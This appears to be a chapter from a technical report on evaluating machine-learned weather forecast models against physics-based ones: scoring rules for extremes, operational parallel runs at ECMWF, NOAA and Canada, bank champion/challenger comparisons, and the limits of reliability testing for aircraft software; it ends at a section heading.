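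### Scores that reward honesty

Forecasters can escape the dilemma by stating probabilities and accepting a *proper score*. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting exactly what they believe. If *G* is the true distribution of outcomes *Y*, *F* is any other forecast and lower scores are better, then:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)]

The Brier score is the simplest example. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − o)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster in the imaginary town who gives a 10% chance of heat every day has an average score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Every other constant forecast scores worse, including 0% (0.10), 50% (0.25) and 100% (0.9).

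For a quantity such as temperature, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. To concentrate on extremes, researchers add up only the thresholds above some high value *t*:

CRPS above t = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here *F(z)* is the forecast probability that the temperature will be *z* or lower, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the observed temperature *y* was *z* or lower. On a mild day, the score still penalizes any probability the forecast put above *t*. Because this threshold-weighted score evaluates only the extreme part of the forecast but includes every day, exaggerating the chance of extremes does not improve the expected score.

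### Three scores and three rankings

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several scores on one set of forecasts in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhang is also the lead author on the paper that found physics-based models superior. The October study compares HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on forecasts one to ten days ahead from 708 starting times in 2022. All four models started from the same analysis, which was also the reference for scoring.

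HRES again ranked first for heat, cold and wind when squared error was calculated only on the records that occurred. HRES ranked last at longer lead times, and Aurora usually ranked first, on a version of squared error that emphasizes extreme values but counts every day. The researchers also converted each model's output into calibrated probabilities and scored them with the threshold-weighted CRPS. HRES then did best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the learned models.

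The models make different mistakes. HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, while Aurora forecast fewer than four for every ten that occurred. The table below shows counts per 100 heat records that occurred, calculated from the published rates pooled over all ranges. The last two columns add up each model's mistakes, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Model | Records missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 10 |
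|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 | 146 | 568 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 | 100 | 729 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 | 84 | 743 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 | 100 | 834 |

HRES goes from last place to first. The ranking of HRES and Aurora reverses when a miss does about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio may well be higher for a hospital preparing for a deadly heatwave, and it may be lower for a construction firm that loses a day's work at every warning.

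The version of squared error that ranked HRES last is not neutral either. Biegert and colleagues note that it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, whereas most emergency services would want the miss penalised more. They also separated the information in each forecast from its systematic errors. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration. A user can correct some of that, for instance by issuing a warning when Aurora's forecast comes close to a record. The costs in the table apply only to the uncorrected forecasts.

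### Learned ensembles and record heat

Using ensembles avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single simulated course of the weather, because each system gives a range of outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles based on Google DeepMind models, the 64-member WeatherNext 2 and the 56-member WeatherGen. They tested forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

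The learned ensembles beat the physics-based one at every forecast range and every threshold, including records. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Depending on the range, 39–45% of the records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

That comparison exaggerates the advantage of machine learning. Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction that shifts and widens the physics-based ensemble's range according to its past errors. The share of records above all members then fell to 9–16%, as low as for WeatherNext 2. This share is not a proper score, since any ensemble can reduce it by spreading its members more widely. The correction improved the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, so the learned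 ensembles kept a smaller lead on that measure.

The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. The headline results use ECMWF's operational analysis. With ERA5 instead, the advantage was inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The two datasets often disagree about what counts as a record. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The researchers therefore turned to observations from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for records were still better than the physics-based ensemble's, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84. The gap in missed records was much narrower. Between 50% and 52% of station records exceeded the forecast of every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

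Wessel and colleagues cover one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since given its physics-based ensemble a finer grid. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also covers 2022 but adds cold and wind. It compares four learned ensembles with the physics-based one on a coarser grid, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. For wind, three were 16–19% better and the fourth, a lightweight version of DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse.

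A score that counts every day can hide where an improvement comes from. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell. Its fewer false alarms are useful, but a user who wanted better warnings of the heatwaves that do arrive would have gained almost nothing. For the deepest cold records, by contrast, all four learned ensembles did better on the events themselves.

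Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested thresholds further beyond the old record. At two standard deviations beyond it, the learned ensembles' lead on heat grew to 55–62%, but only 28 cases in the whole year were that extreme, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The lead may also have grown partly because the physics-based model's climate differs slightly from that of ERA5, which defines the records.

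Finally, they repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. The ranking for temperature reversed when they changed only the data used to measure the errors. HRES remained better at forecasting the intensity of observed wind records whichever reference they used. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that learned models fail beyond their training range. Learned ensembles now have better results for record heat, though mostly from a single year. Institutions have more reason to be cautious about using learned models to forecast extreme wind.

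### When the test resembles the training

A learned model has an advantage when the test uses the same score it was trained to minimise. In the imaginary town, a model trained on squared error learns to predict 31, and that prediction then scores well on squared error. The physics-based model was not trained to minimise any single score over the whole forecast.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same correction. Their method, which builds on *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), uses past pairs of forecasts and outcomes to convert each single forecast into a probability distribution, assuming only that a higher forecast should mean a higher distribution of outcomes. After this correction, GraphCast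 beat HRES on monthly records for pressure, temperature, wind and rain in 2020, at every forecast range tested. This result shows the forecasts' potential rather than their performance in use, because the correction was fitted to the same year's outcomes that it was scored on, which no forecaster has in advance. Someone who uses the raw forecasts also gets their biases.

A test can also favour a learned model by treating the dataset it trained on as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with a physics-based one. Measured against ERA5, all four had better overall temperature scores than the physics-based ensemble. Measured against ECMWF's operational analysis, the three that had trained only on ERA5 were 43–61% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead, while WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on the operational data, was 31% better.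 The operational analysis also favours the physics-based model that helped to produce it, so station measurements are a better reference where they exist.

The simplest form of the problem is a model trained on the data used to test it. Developers keep adding recent years to the training data, so a year suitable for testing one version may be in the training data for the next. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts in Africa, recommends that weather centres track this continuously and flag when a model's training period begins to overlap the evaluation period.

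### The WP-MIP comparison

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, supports a shared test meant to reduce these biases. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, which began in late 2024. By July 2026, 11 institutions, including the weather services of China, Japan, Germany, Canada and the United States, had contributed physics-based, learned or hybrid forecasts.

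Each contributor makes 122 ten-day forecasts, starting every third day through 2024. The organisers chose that year because many learned models train on data up to 2022, with fine-tuning on somewhat later data. Contributors can submit one set of forecasts started from their own analysis and another started from ECMWF's. Comparing the two sets helps to separate the quality of a model from the quality of its starting point. Analyses from five centres serve as references, so that no model benefits from being scored only against its own centre's analysis.

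The early results show how misleading one score can be. Beyond seven days, the Chinese weather service's learned model had the smallest root mean square error in temperature at a height of about 5.5 km. It did so by smoothing away the features it could not predict, so its forecasts resembled the average of an ensemble. Nudged hybrid forecasts had errors 0.1–0.2 °C larger than those of the learned models guiding them, probably because the hybrids kept realistic small-scale detail, and a storm in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the forecast put it and one where it was. An institution that ranked the systems by this error alone would choose the smoothest forecast. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues therefore treat a competitive score as necessary but not sufficient. They plan to add tests of physical realism and evaluations in which forecasters judge rainfall maps without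 knowing which model made them.

WP-MIP does not yet include ensembles, which now provide the strongest evidence for learned models. Its only test year is 2024, and a single year contains few rare events. That year will also become less useful as a test as developers start training on it. An institution can use WP-MIP to decide which systems to examine more closely, but it still has to write its own test.

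### Writing a test around users' worst cases

An acceptance test should start from the decisions people make with the system. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), which concerns Indian monsoon forecasts, argues that a test meant to guide adoption must reflect operational constraints and society's needs as well as meteorology. In *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) apply this by asking specific questions about each hazard. They ask where and when a tropical cyclone will make landfall. For a heatwave, they ask about the overnight low as well as the daytime high, because people die when nights are too hot for them to recover.

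For the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, the verdict on learned models depends on which temperature is tested. ECMWF's AIFS beat the physics-based forecast of the daytime peak at every range, but none of the three learned models tested beat the physics-based forecast of the overnight low. A test of the peak alone would have missed the overnight low, which mattered most to people without air conditioning. Many learned models are trained on data through 2022, so their developers should also confirm that this heatwave was not in the training data.

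An institution can build its own test in these steps, and should write down every choice before it sees any results:

1. **Ask each group of users which failure would hurt them most.** The inventory of the old system's users supplies the list. The answer should name a place, a variable, a threshold and the notice they need, for example "three days' warning of a night above 25 °C in the city".

2. **Define the worst case from earlier data.** Thresholds based on past records or on known points of harm prevent anyone from picking the events after seeing which ones the new system handled well.

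3. **Score every forecast in the operating period.** *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which proposes test rules for forecasts sent to small farmers, warns against scoring only the forecasts made a set number of days before a real event. McGovern and colleagues add "marginal" days, when conditions approached an extreme without reaching it, to catch models that cry wolf. On marginal days for severe storms, the learned models generally predicted too much risk.

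4. **Agree on the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm.** Users should set this ratio. If they cannot agree, the institution can publish the result for several ratios and state where the winner changes.

5. **Give each worst case its own standard and margin.** An average lets a thousand slightly better ordinary days hide one failed warning. Requiring a pass on every case does not make it easier for a bad system to slip through, but it does make it easier for a good one to fail by chance, so the list should be short.

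6. **Use independent measurements and unseen dates.** The reference should come from stations or other instruments where possible, and the test period should begin after all training and fine-tuning data end.

7. **Test the product that users will receive.** Most weather services correct a model's raw output before they issue a forecast. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, applied a common correction to WeatherNext 2 and improved its overall temperature score by 29%. Before the correction, the ensemble had predicted about a third as many heat records as occurred. Afterwards it predicted about twice as many.

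8. **Count separate events.** One heatwave can fill thousands of grid cells for a week and still be a single piece of evidence. Wang and colleagues allowed for part of this by resampling whole weeks when they calculated their intervals. The test should state the smallest number of separate events that can support a decision.

For a city's heat-warning service, the finished rule could require both systems to issue a forecast every morning from May to September for two summers, and the city to compare the forecasts with readings from its own weather stations. A missed dangerous night will carry the same penalty as ten false alarms. The learned system will pass if the 95% interval excludes a total penalty more than 5% above the old system's. If fewer than eight separate heatwaves occur, the result will be inconclusive, and the old system will continue to trigger the warnings.

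## Running both systems in parallel

Tests on past data usually give a learned system complete inputs and plenty of time. In live service, observations can arrive late, a satellite can fail, or another program can reject a file because someone renamed it. Institutions therefore run the new system beside the old one for a while before they rely on it. This lets them compare the accuracy of the two systems and check whether the new one delivers its output on time every day.

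### From hidden output to the switch

Both systems should receive the same inputs at the same time, including any gaps and errors. Learned weather models that start from the physics-based analysis come close to this automatically, although both forecasts then share any mistakes in the analysis. The developers should also leave the new system unchanged during the run, because the results apply only to the version that produced them.

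The operators store every output, with its time and version number, before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise a team could rerun a bad forecast with a corrected model and count the better result. In the 2026 trial of AIFS v2, ECMWF numbered its test files 0105 to distinguish them from operational files, which are numbered 0001.

At first, users see only the old system's output, so a fault in the new system harms nobody. The new system's predictions also can't affect the outcomes used to judge them. If doctors treat a patient because of a learned system's warning, the patient may never develop the predicted illness, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

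Once the new output looks sound, users receive it under restrictions. ECMWF calls this stage the release candidate phase, and its latest physics-based upgrade entered it in February 2026. ECMWF offered users the new forecasts in near real time but told them not to use the forecasts in operations, redistribute them or post them on social media (*IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase*, 2026). Users spend these weeks checking their own software. ECMWF sends some customers a batch of test files and marks the data feed "Ready to migrate" only after the customer confirms that the files are satisfactory.

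While both systems run, the team studies the cases where they differ most to find out which was right and why. Some differences are faults, and others are improvements that worsen the usual scores. Chantry and colleagues found that the single forecast from AIFS v2 was less smooth than its predecessor's, which slightly worsened some of its scores, but they judged it more useful anyway. ECMWF reported that v2 also represents the large overturning circulation of the tropics more realistically, without a matching gain in scores.

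Both judgements are reasonable, but developers who can overrule a score after seeing it have a lot of freedom. NOAA gives some of this work to a Model Evaluation Group, which links modellers and forecasters. The group helps write the test plan, identifies the important measures and lists key weather events to examine (Manikin, 2020). The group's official evaluation of GFS version 16 covered about a year and a half of forecasts for past dates, according to NOAA's *Model Evaluation Group (MEG)*.

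The run also needs an end date and a rule for deciding what happens then. Without a date, the institution may keep paying for two systems because nobody wants to choose. In its spring 2026 briefing for users, ECMWF said that its new seasonal forecasting system, SEAS6, was due to run alongside SEAS5 from late in the third quarter, and that SEAS5 would issue its last forecast in January 2027. The rule should state which results lead to a switch, which extend the run and for how long, and which end the project. It should also name the person who decides.

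### ECMWF's long public trial

Three weather services have taken learned or hybrid global systems through this process, with different results for the old forecast.

| System | Public trial began | Became operational | Old physics-based forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's AIFS | October 2023 | 25 February 2025 | Continues |
| NOAA's AIGFS and AIGEFS | May 2025 | December 2025 | Continues |
| Canada's hybrid | June 2025 | 26 May 2026 | Replaced by the hybrid |

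ECMWF released AIFS forecasts as open data, four times a day, for 16 months before declaring the model operational. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes faults in the trial version that a summary score could easily hide. The trial version forecast too much drizzle and sometimes produced negative amounts of rain. In some places it predicted more rain from convection, the process behind showers and thunderstorms, than rain in total.

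The developers fixed these faults by building limits into the network. A final step sets any negative rainfall to zero, then calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total, between 0 and 1. The limits made the rain forecasts physically possible and also more accurate, because the network no longer had to learn to output exactly zero on dry days.

The version that ECMWF put into service in February 2025 had new limits, more variables and a different training schedule from the trial version it replaced. Six months later, ECMWF released version 1.1 to correct a problem with the first version's rain forecasts. A long trial of one version is only indirect evidence about a retrained successor, so each new version needs its own parallel run.

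ECMWF kept running the IFS after AIFS became operational, so the comparison between them continued. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan wrote in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the centre could now begin to study how the model handled individual events, using feedback from forecasters. They were encouraged that AIFS had accurately predicted, four days ahead, heavy snow on the US Gulf Coast on 21 January 2025, an event expected there about once a century. One success is weak evidence of skill in rare weather, especially when the developers chose the example, but it shows that the model can forecast an event with few or no precedents in its training data.

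The learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025, after its own real-time testing. Lang and Magnusson reported in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% for conditions above the surface. When they scored both ensembles against weather station observations, the physics-based one was still better for wind near the ground. They also listed known faults, including traces of rain in deserts and false cold spells in mountains and around the Red Sea after the seventh day of the forecast. Forecasters can work around known faults, so this list may have been as useful to them as the scores.

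*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that, over 2025 as a whole, the learned systems' errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based systems. Rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to an extra half-day to a day of useful forecast. AIFS located tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimated their strength. In October 2025, the advisory committee that receives ECMWF's scores each year noted that the learned forecasts changed less from one run to the next, and that AIFS had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months, as had several other learned models.

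### NOAA's shorter trial and pooled ensemble

NOAA held a shorter public trial through Project EAGLE, a joint effort of its research laboratories and the National Weather Service. *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, by Frolov, Wang and colleagues, described a single learned forecast and a learned ensemble, both running twice a day, which NOAA would compare with its other models in real time. The demonstration began in May 2025, and both systems entered service seven months later, in December. NOAA also tested the models on past dates, but the live evidence on hurricanes was limited to one Atlantic season.

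The developers knew before launch that AIGFS was weak on cyclone intensity. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reported the problem in October. NOAA could defend launching AIGFS anyway because forecasters kept the GFS. The launch would have been hard to justify if the learned model had replaced the GFS.

It is unclear from NOAA's public documents which version first included the fix, and therefore which forecasts to use in judging it. According to a NOAA change log, version 1.0 already had a new error measure, which made its intensity forecasts comparable to those of the GFS. But the National Weather Service announced a similar measure as new in version 1.1, the upgrade of 27 July 2026. The July notice covers only AIGFS, not the ensemble.

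The National Weather Service also did not publish scores for its learned and hybrid systems until they had been in service for six months. *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced two web pages, opened on 17 June, that show how the systems perform against observations and analyses. Users who had to decide in December whether to trust the systems would have benefited from those pages during the trial.

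NOAA's hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, combines 31 forecasts from the physics-based ensemble, GEFS, with 31 from a machine-learning ensemble, AIGEFS. Both ensembles start from the same slightly varied conditions. AIGEFS also uses several versions of its network that the developers saved during training, so its forecasts reflect uncertainty about the model as well as the starting weather. If 20 of the 62 forecasts predict rain, the estimated chance of rain is about 32%.

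Wang and colleagues found AIGEFS alone only comparable to GEFS, yet the pool beat both. An average can beat two equally good forecasts if their errors differ. If each forecast has error variance σ² and the errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average's error is:

σ² (1 + r) / 2

If the errors of two equally accurate forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts reduces the typical error by about 13%. If the correlation is 1, the forecasts always make the same mistake and averaging doesn't help. Sop Nkuiate and Evans (2026) found the same pattern in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, which combined ECMWF's learned ensemble with the Met Office's detailed physics-based ensemble to forecast temperature and wind in the UK. Blending improved forecasts overall, especially when the models tended to make different kinds of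 errors.

Some of the pool's advantage comes from its size. For a well-calibrated ensemble with *M* members, the expected CRPS is proportional to 1 + 1/M, so going from 31 to 62 members improves the score by about 1.6% even if the new members are the same kind as the old ones. Drawing 31 members at random from the pool would make the comparison fairer. Pooling also cannot remove errors that both halves share, such as a mistake in the analysis, and it can make forecasts worse where one half is better than the other. HGEFS predicts hurricane intensity worse than GEFS does, probably because half its members make storms too weak.

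### Canada's steered physics model

*Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* (2024), by Husain and colleagues, sets out the nudging method that Canada's hybrid relies on. It first compares Canada's physics-based model, GEM, with GraphCast on 122 forecasts from the winter and summer of 2022. GraphCast predicted broad weather patterns better, particularly at longer range, but blurred smaller features. One day ahead, only features larger than about 1,000 km appeared at close to full strength, and by the third to fifth day that limit had risen to roughly 2,500 km.

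Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*, explain the blurring mathematically. For features of a given size, let *ρ* be the correlation between forecast and reality, and *Γ* the strength of the forecast features relative to the real ones. Their squared error, as a share of the natural variation at that size, works out as:

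1 + Γ² − 2Γρ

Squared error is smallest when Γ, the strength of the forecast's features relative to the observed ones, equals ρ, the correlation between the two. If the correlation is 0.3, a forecast with full-strength features has an error of 1.4, and one with features at 30% strength has an error of 0.91. Training on squared error therefore weakens features the network can't place correctly, and copying those weakened features into GEM would spoil its forecast.

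The Canadian version, *spectral nudging*, avoids this by correcting only the largest weather patterns. In simplified form:

dx/dt = F(x) + L(x_ML − x) / τ

Here *F(x)* is the change that GEM's equations give, and *x_ML* is the learned forecast for the same time. *L* keeps only the broad patterns in the difference between the two models, and *τ* sets how gently the correction acts. The correction applies fully to temperature and wind patterns longer than 2,750 km and fades to zero at 2,200 km.

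Canada opened the experimental hybrid to outside users in June 2025. Its learned part, GEML, is Canada's retrained version of GraphCast. Environment and Climate Change Canada announced that the hybrid extended useful forecasts by about half a day at day seven, and it invited users to explore the data before the switch. Fortier (2025) described the hybrid as running "in parallel-operations", with launch expected in winter 2026. The target later moved to April and then to 20 May. The weather service's data team, MSC GeoMet (2026), dated the final switch to the midday UTC run on 26 May, although the French text of its notice says 25 May.

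By then the hybrid had run for more than a year. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada, staff systematically compared its forecasts with the operational ones while meteorologists monitored how it forecast temperature, precipitation and storms. They also tested it on past storms. Repeated delays during a parallel run are a good sign if the team uses the extra time to fix problems, but the notices include no explanation for these delays.

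The official account overstates the benefits. In *Canada to launch hybrid AI weather model to strengthen forecasting* (2026), Environment and Climate Change Canada promised better forecasts at all ranges and said the six-day forecast would be as accurate as the old five-day one. That one-day gain is twice what the department had told data users. In the same month, Separovic and colleagues reported negligible improvement in the first 72 hours and relatively small gains near the ground at every range, so someone who checks tomorrow's temperature will hardly notice the change.

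Separovic and colleagues are working on the first three days of the forecast. They retrained GEML with an error measure that does not reward letting forecast patterns fade, which allowed them to steer smaller patterns and to steer closer to the ground. Errors two to five days ahead were 5–15% lower than in the unsteered model. Later in the forecast, this version was up to 10% worse than the hybrid that Canada put into service, so no single setting is best at every range.

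ECMWF has tested the same method on its own physics-based model. Polichtchouk (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, reports gains of 12 to 18 hours outside the tropics and up to a day and a half in the tropics. Forecasts of storm tracks improved, and forecasts of intensity were comparable to the unsteered model's. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) extends the method to an ensemble by steering each physics-based member towards a matching machine-learning member.

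Canada's switch also meant that the public could no longer compare the hybrid with a current forecast from the old system, because every product from the country's main global forecast now comes from the hybrid. Users of ECMWF and NOAA forecasts can still make that comparison.

### How long the run has to be

A year of daily comparisons contains less information than 365 separate tests. Weather patterns last for days, so if the learned system beats the old one on Monday, it will probably beat it on Tuesday for the same reason. Let *ρ* now be the correlation between one day's difference in scores and the next day's. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day, the number of independent days that would give the same information is roughly:

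n_eff = n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 365 days are worth about 122.

| Day-to-day correlation | Independent days in a 90-day run | Independent days in a 365-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 365 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 243 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 122 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 41 |

Suppose the learned system's temperature error is 0.1 °C smaller on average, and the daily difference between the two systems' errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the correlation between one day's difference and the next is 0.5, the 95% interval after 90 days extends about 0.18 °C either side of the average, so the new system could still be worse. After a year the interval extends about 0.09 °C either side, which is just narrow enough to exclude zero. An analyst who treated the days as independent would have excluded zero after about three months.

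The institution can estimate the correlation from the first few months of the run, or from forecasts for past dates, and set the run's length accordingly. It should use the correlation of the *difference* between the systems, which may be much lower than the weather's. Running four forecasts a day instead of one adds little information, because forecasts six hours apart are usually very similar.

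Comparing the two systems on rare events takes a much longer parallel run than comparing their average scores. An event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 90% chance of not happening during a one-year run. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the institution would have to run both systems for 29 years.

A run without failures also proves less than it seems to. If the system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

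(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 365 days without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.8%, or three failures a year. If those days provide only as much evidence as 122 independent days, the upper bound rises to about 2.5%, or nine failures a year. Showing that a forecast fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take 30,000 independent runs without a failure, which is more than 20 years at four runs a day. Aircraft makers face far stricter targets than one failure in 10,000.

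Institutions can partly solve this problem. Canada tested its hybrid on past storms, which adds rare events with little effort, provided the learned model did not train on them. A global service can also collect rare events from many places. The Gulf Coast snow was a once-in-a-century event locally, but events that rare for their location happen somewhere in the world every year. This helps less if one region's rare events have causes not found elsewhere, and it does not help a city that needs to know about its own worst flood.

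How long the two systems run in parallel can also depend on users' needs. ECMWF's 50r1 upgrade, which changed the forecasts substantially, had a release candidate phase of about 12 weeks. The next version, 50r2, should leave the weather forecasts essentially unchanged, but ECMWF plans a six-month phase because the file format will change and many users will have to adapt their software.

### How banks replace scorecards and capital models

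Banks use a similar procedure to replace their points-based credit scorecards. The *champion* model is used for current lending decisions, while a *challenger* scores the same applications in the background. The bank later checks which model better separated the borrowers who repaid from those who did not. If the challenger does well, the bank may use it to decide a small random share of applications before replacing the champion.

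Lenders wait much longer than forecasters to learn whether a prediction was right. They commonly treat a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days late, and judge a model on defaults in the 12 months after each application. A bank that collects a year of applications therefore needs two years to get the full result. The economy may change in that time, and a challenger that did well while jobs were plentiful may do worse in a recession.

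US supervisors set the pattern for independent validation in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They asked banks to check whether a model's design made sense, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. When developers adjusted a model, the agencies recommended testing both versions against the same outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, it probably needed more changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaced the original.

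The rules are stricter for models that help set a bank's required capital, the cushion it must hold against losses. European Union law requires a bank to have used broadly compliant rating systems in its own risk management for at least three years before it first qualifies to use them in calculating required capital. This rule makes it harder for a bank to show its supervisor a model that understates its risk while using another to make lending decisions.

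The United States required its largest banks to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, alongside the existing rules, for at least four consecutive quarters. The banks reported the new figures to their supervisors, but the existing rules still determined how much capital they had to hold. A bank gains when its own model produces a lower capital requirement, so the parallel run let supervisors see the effect before allowing it. The rule took effect in 2008, but regulators did not release the first group of banks from the parallel run until 2014.

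The European Central Bank added machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects banks to be able to explain these models adequately and to show that their performance justifies their complexity. A machine learning model that predicts defaults only slightly better than a scorecard may therefore be a poor replacement for it, even if a long parallel run shows that the improvement is real.

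### Reliance and missing outcomes

During a parallel run, forecasters know that the new system is on trial, so they compare it with the old one and question anything odd. Once the new system is familiar, or the old one is gone, they may accept a bad forecast that they would have caught during the trial. Other services also start to use the new output. The European flood forecasting services of Copernicus, for example, now include AIFS forecasts in their operational displays, so an error in AIFS can affect people who never look at a weather model.

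In some fields, such as fraud detection, opponents adapt to the system in use. During the trial, the old system still blocks the payments, so the learned system running in the background is tested on fraud designed to get past the written rules. Its advantage may shrink once it starts blocking payments and criminals look for its weaknesses. An institution can learn about such reactions only by letting the new system make some real decisions, preferably for a small random group at first, whose results it can compare with everyone else's.

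Lending also has outcomes that nobody ever sees. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The champion approves 600 of them, while the challenger would approve 620, of whom 540 are the same people. The bank finds out whether the champion's 600 repay, including the 60 whom the challenger would have rejected. It learns nothing about the 80 whom only the challenger would have approved, because it turned them down. If most of them would have repaid, the challenger is much better than the champion, but if many would have defaulted, it may be worse. Running both models for longer adds more applicants to each group but still doesn't show whether the ones the bank turned down would have repaid.

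The bank can find out by lending to a random sample of the 80 and accepting some losses. Or it can estimate their behaviour from similar borrowers it approved, but that assumes the champion had no good reason to reject them. Hospitals have the same problem when only patients with a positive scan have a biopsy. If a learned system and the old method both miss a tumour, the parallel run records agreement, and the hospital finds the error only if someone follows up the patients both cleared.

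## Certifying learned systems in aircraft, where testing cannot prove enough

A year of parallel running can show which of two weather models makes smaller errors, but it can't show that flight software is safe enough, because the failures that matter most should almost never happen. For large civil aircraft, regulators want any failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This target is less extreme than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

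### How long testing would take

After *n* hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is again about 3/n. To lower that limit to one failure per billion hours, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. The fleet of 1,000 would log only about 100 million hours over its 30-year life. Even with no failures, the limit would be 30 times the target, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

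*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that fails on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing faults could shorten testing. They used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. Later faults take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from large systems in which about a third of the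 faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. A system that takes one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it could complete enough tests in 1.3 years. A flight control system reads ten or more inputs a second, so at the same processing speed, testing it would take at least as long as operating it.

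Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is:

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run another billion is about one in a million. Engineers could start with more confidence if they trusted the method that produced the program, but a good record justifies less trust than they might expect. If a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, the same reasoning puts its chance of succeeding on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short.

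### What certifiers accept instead

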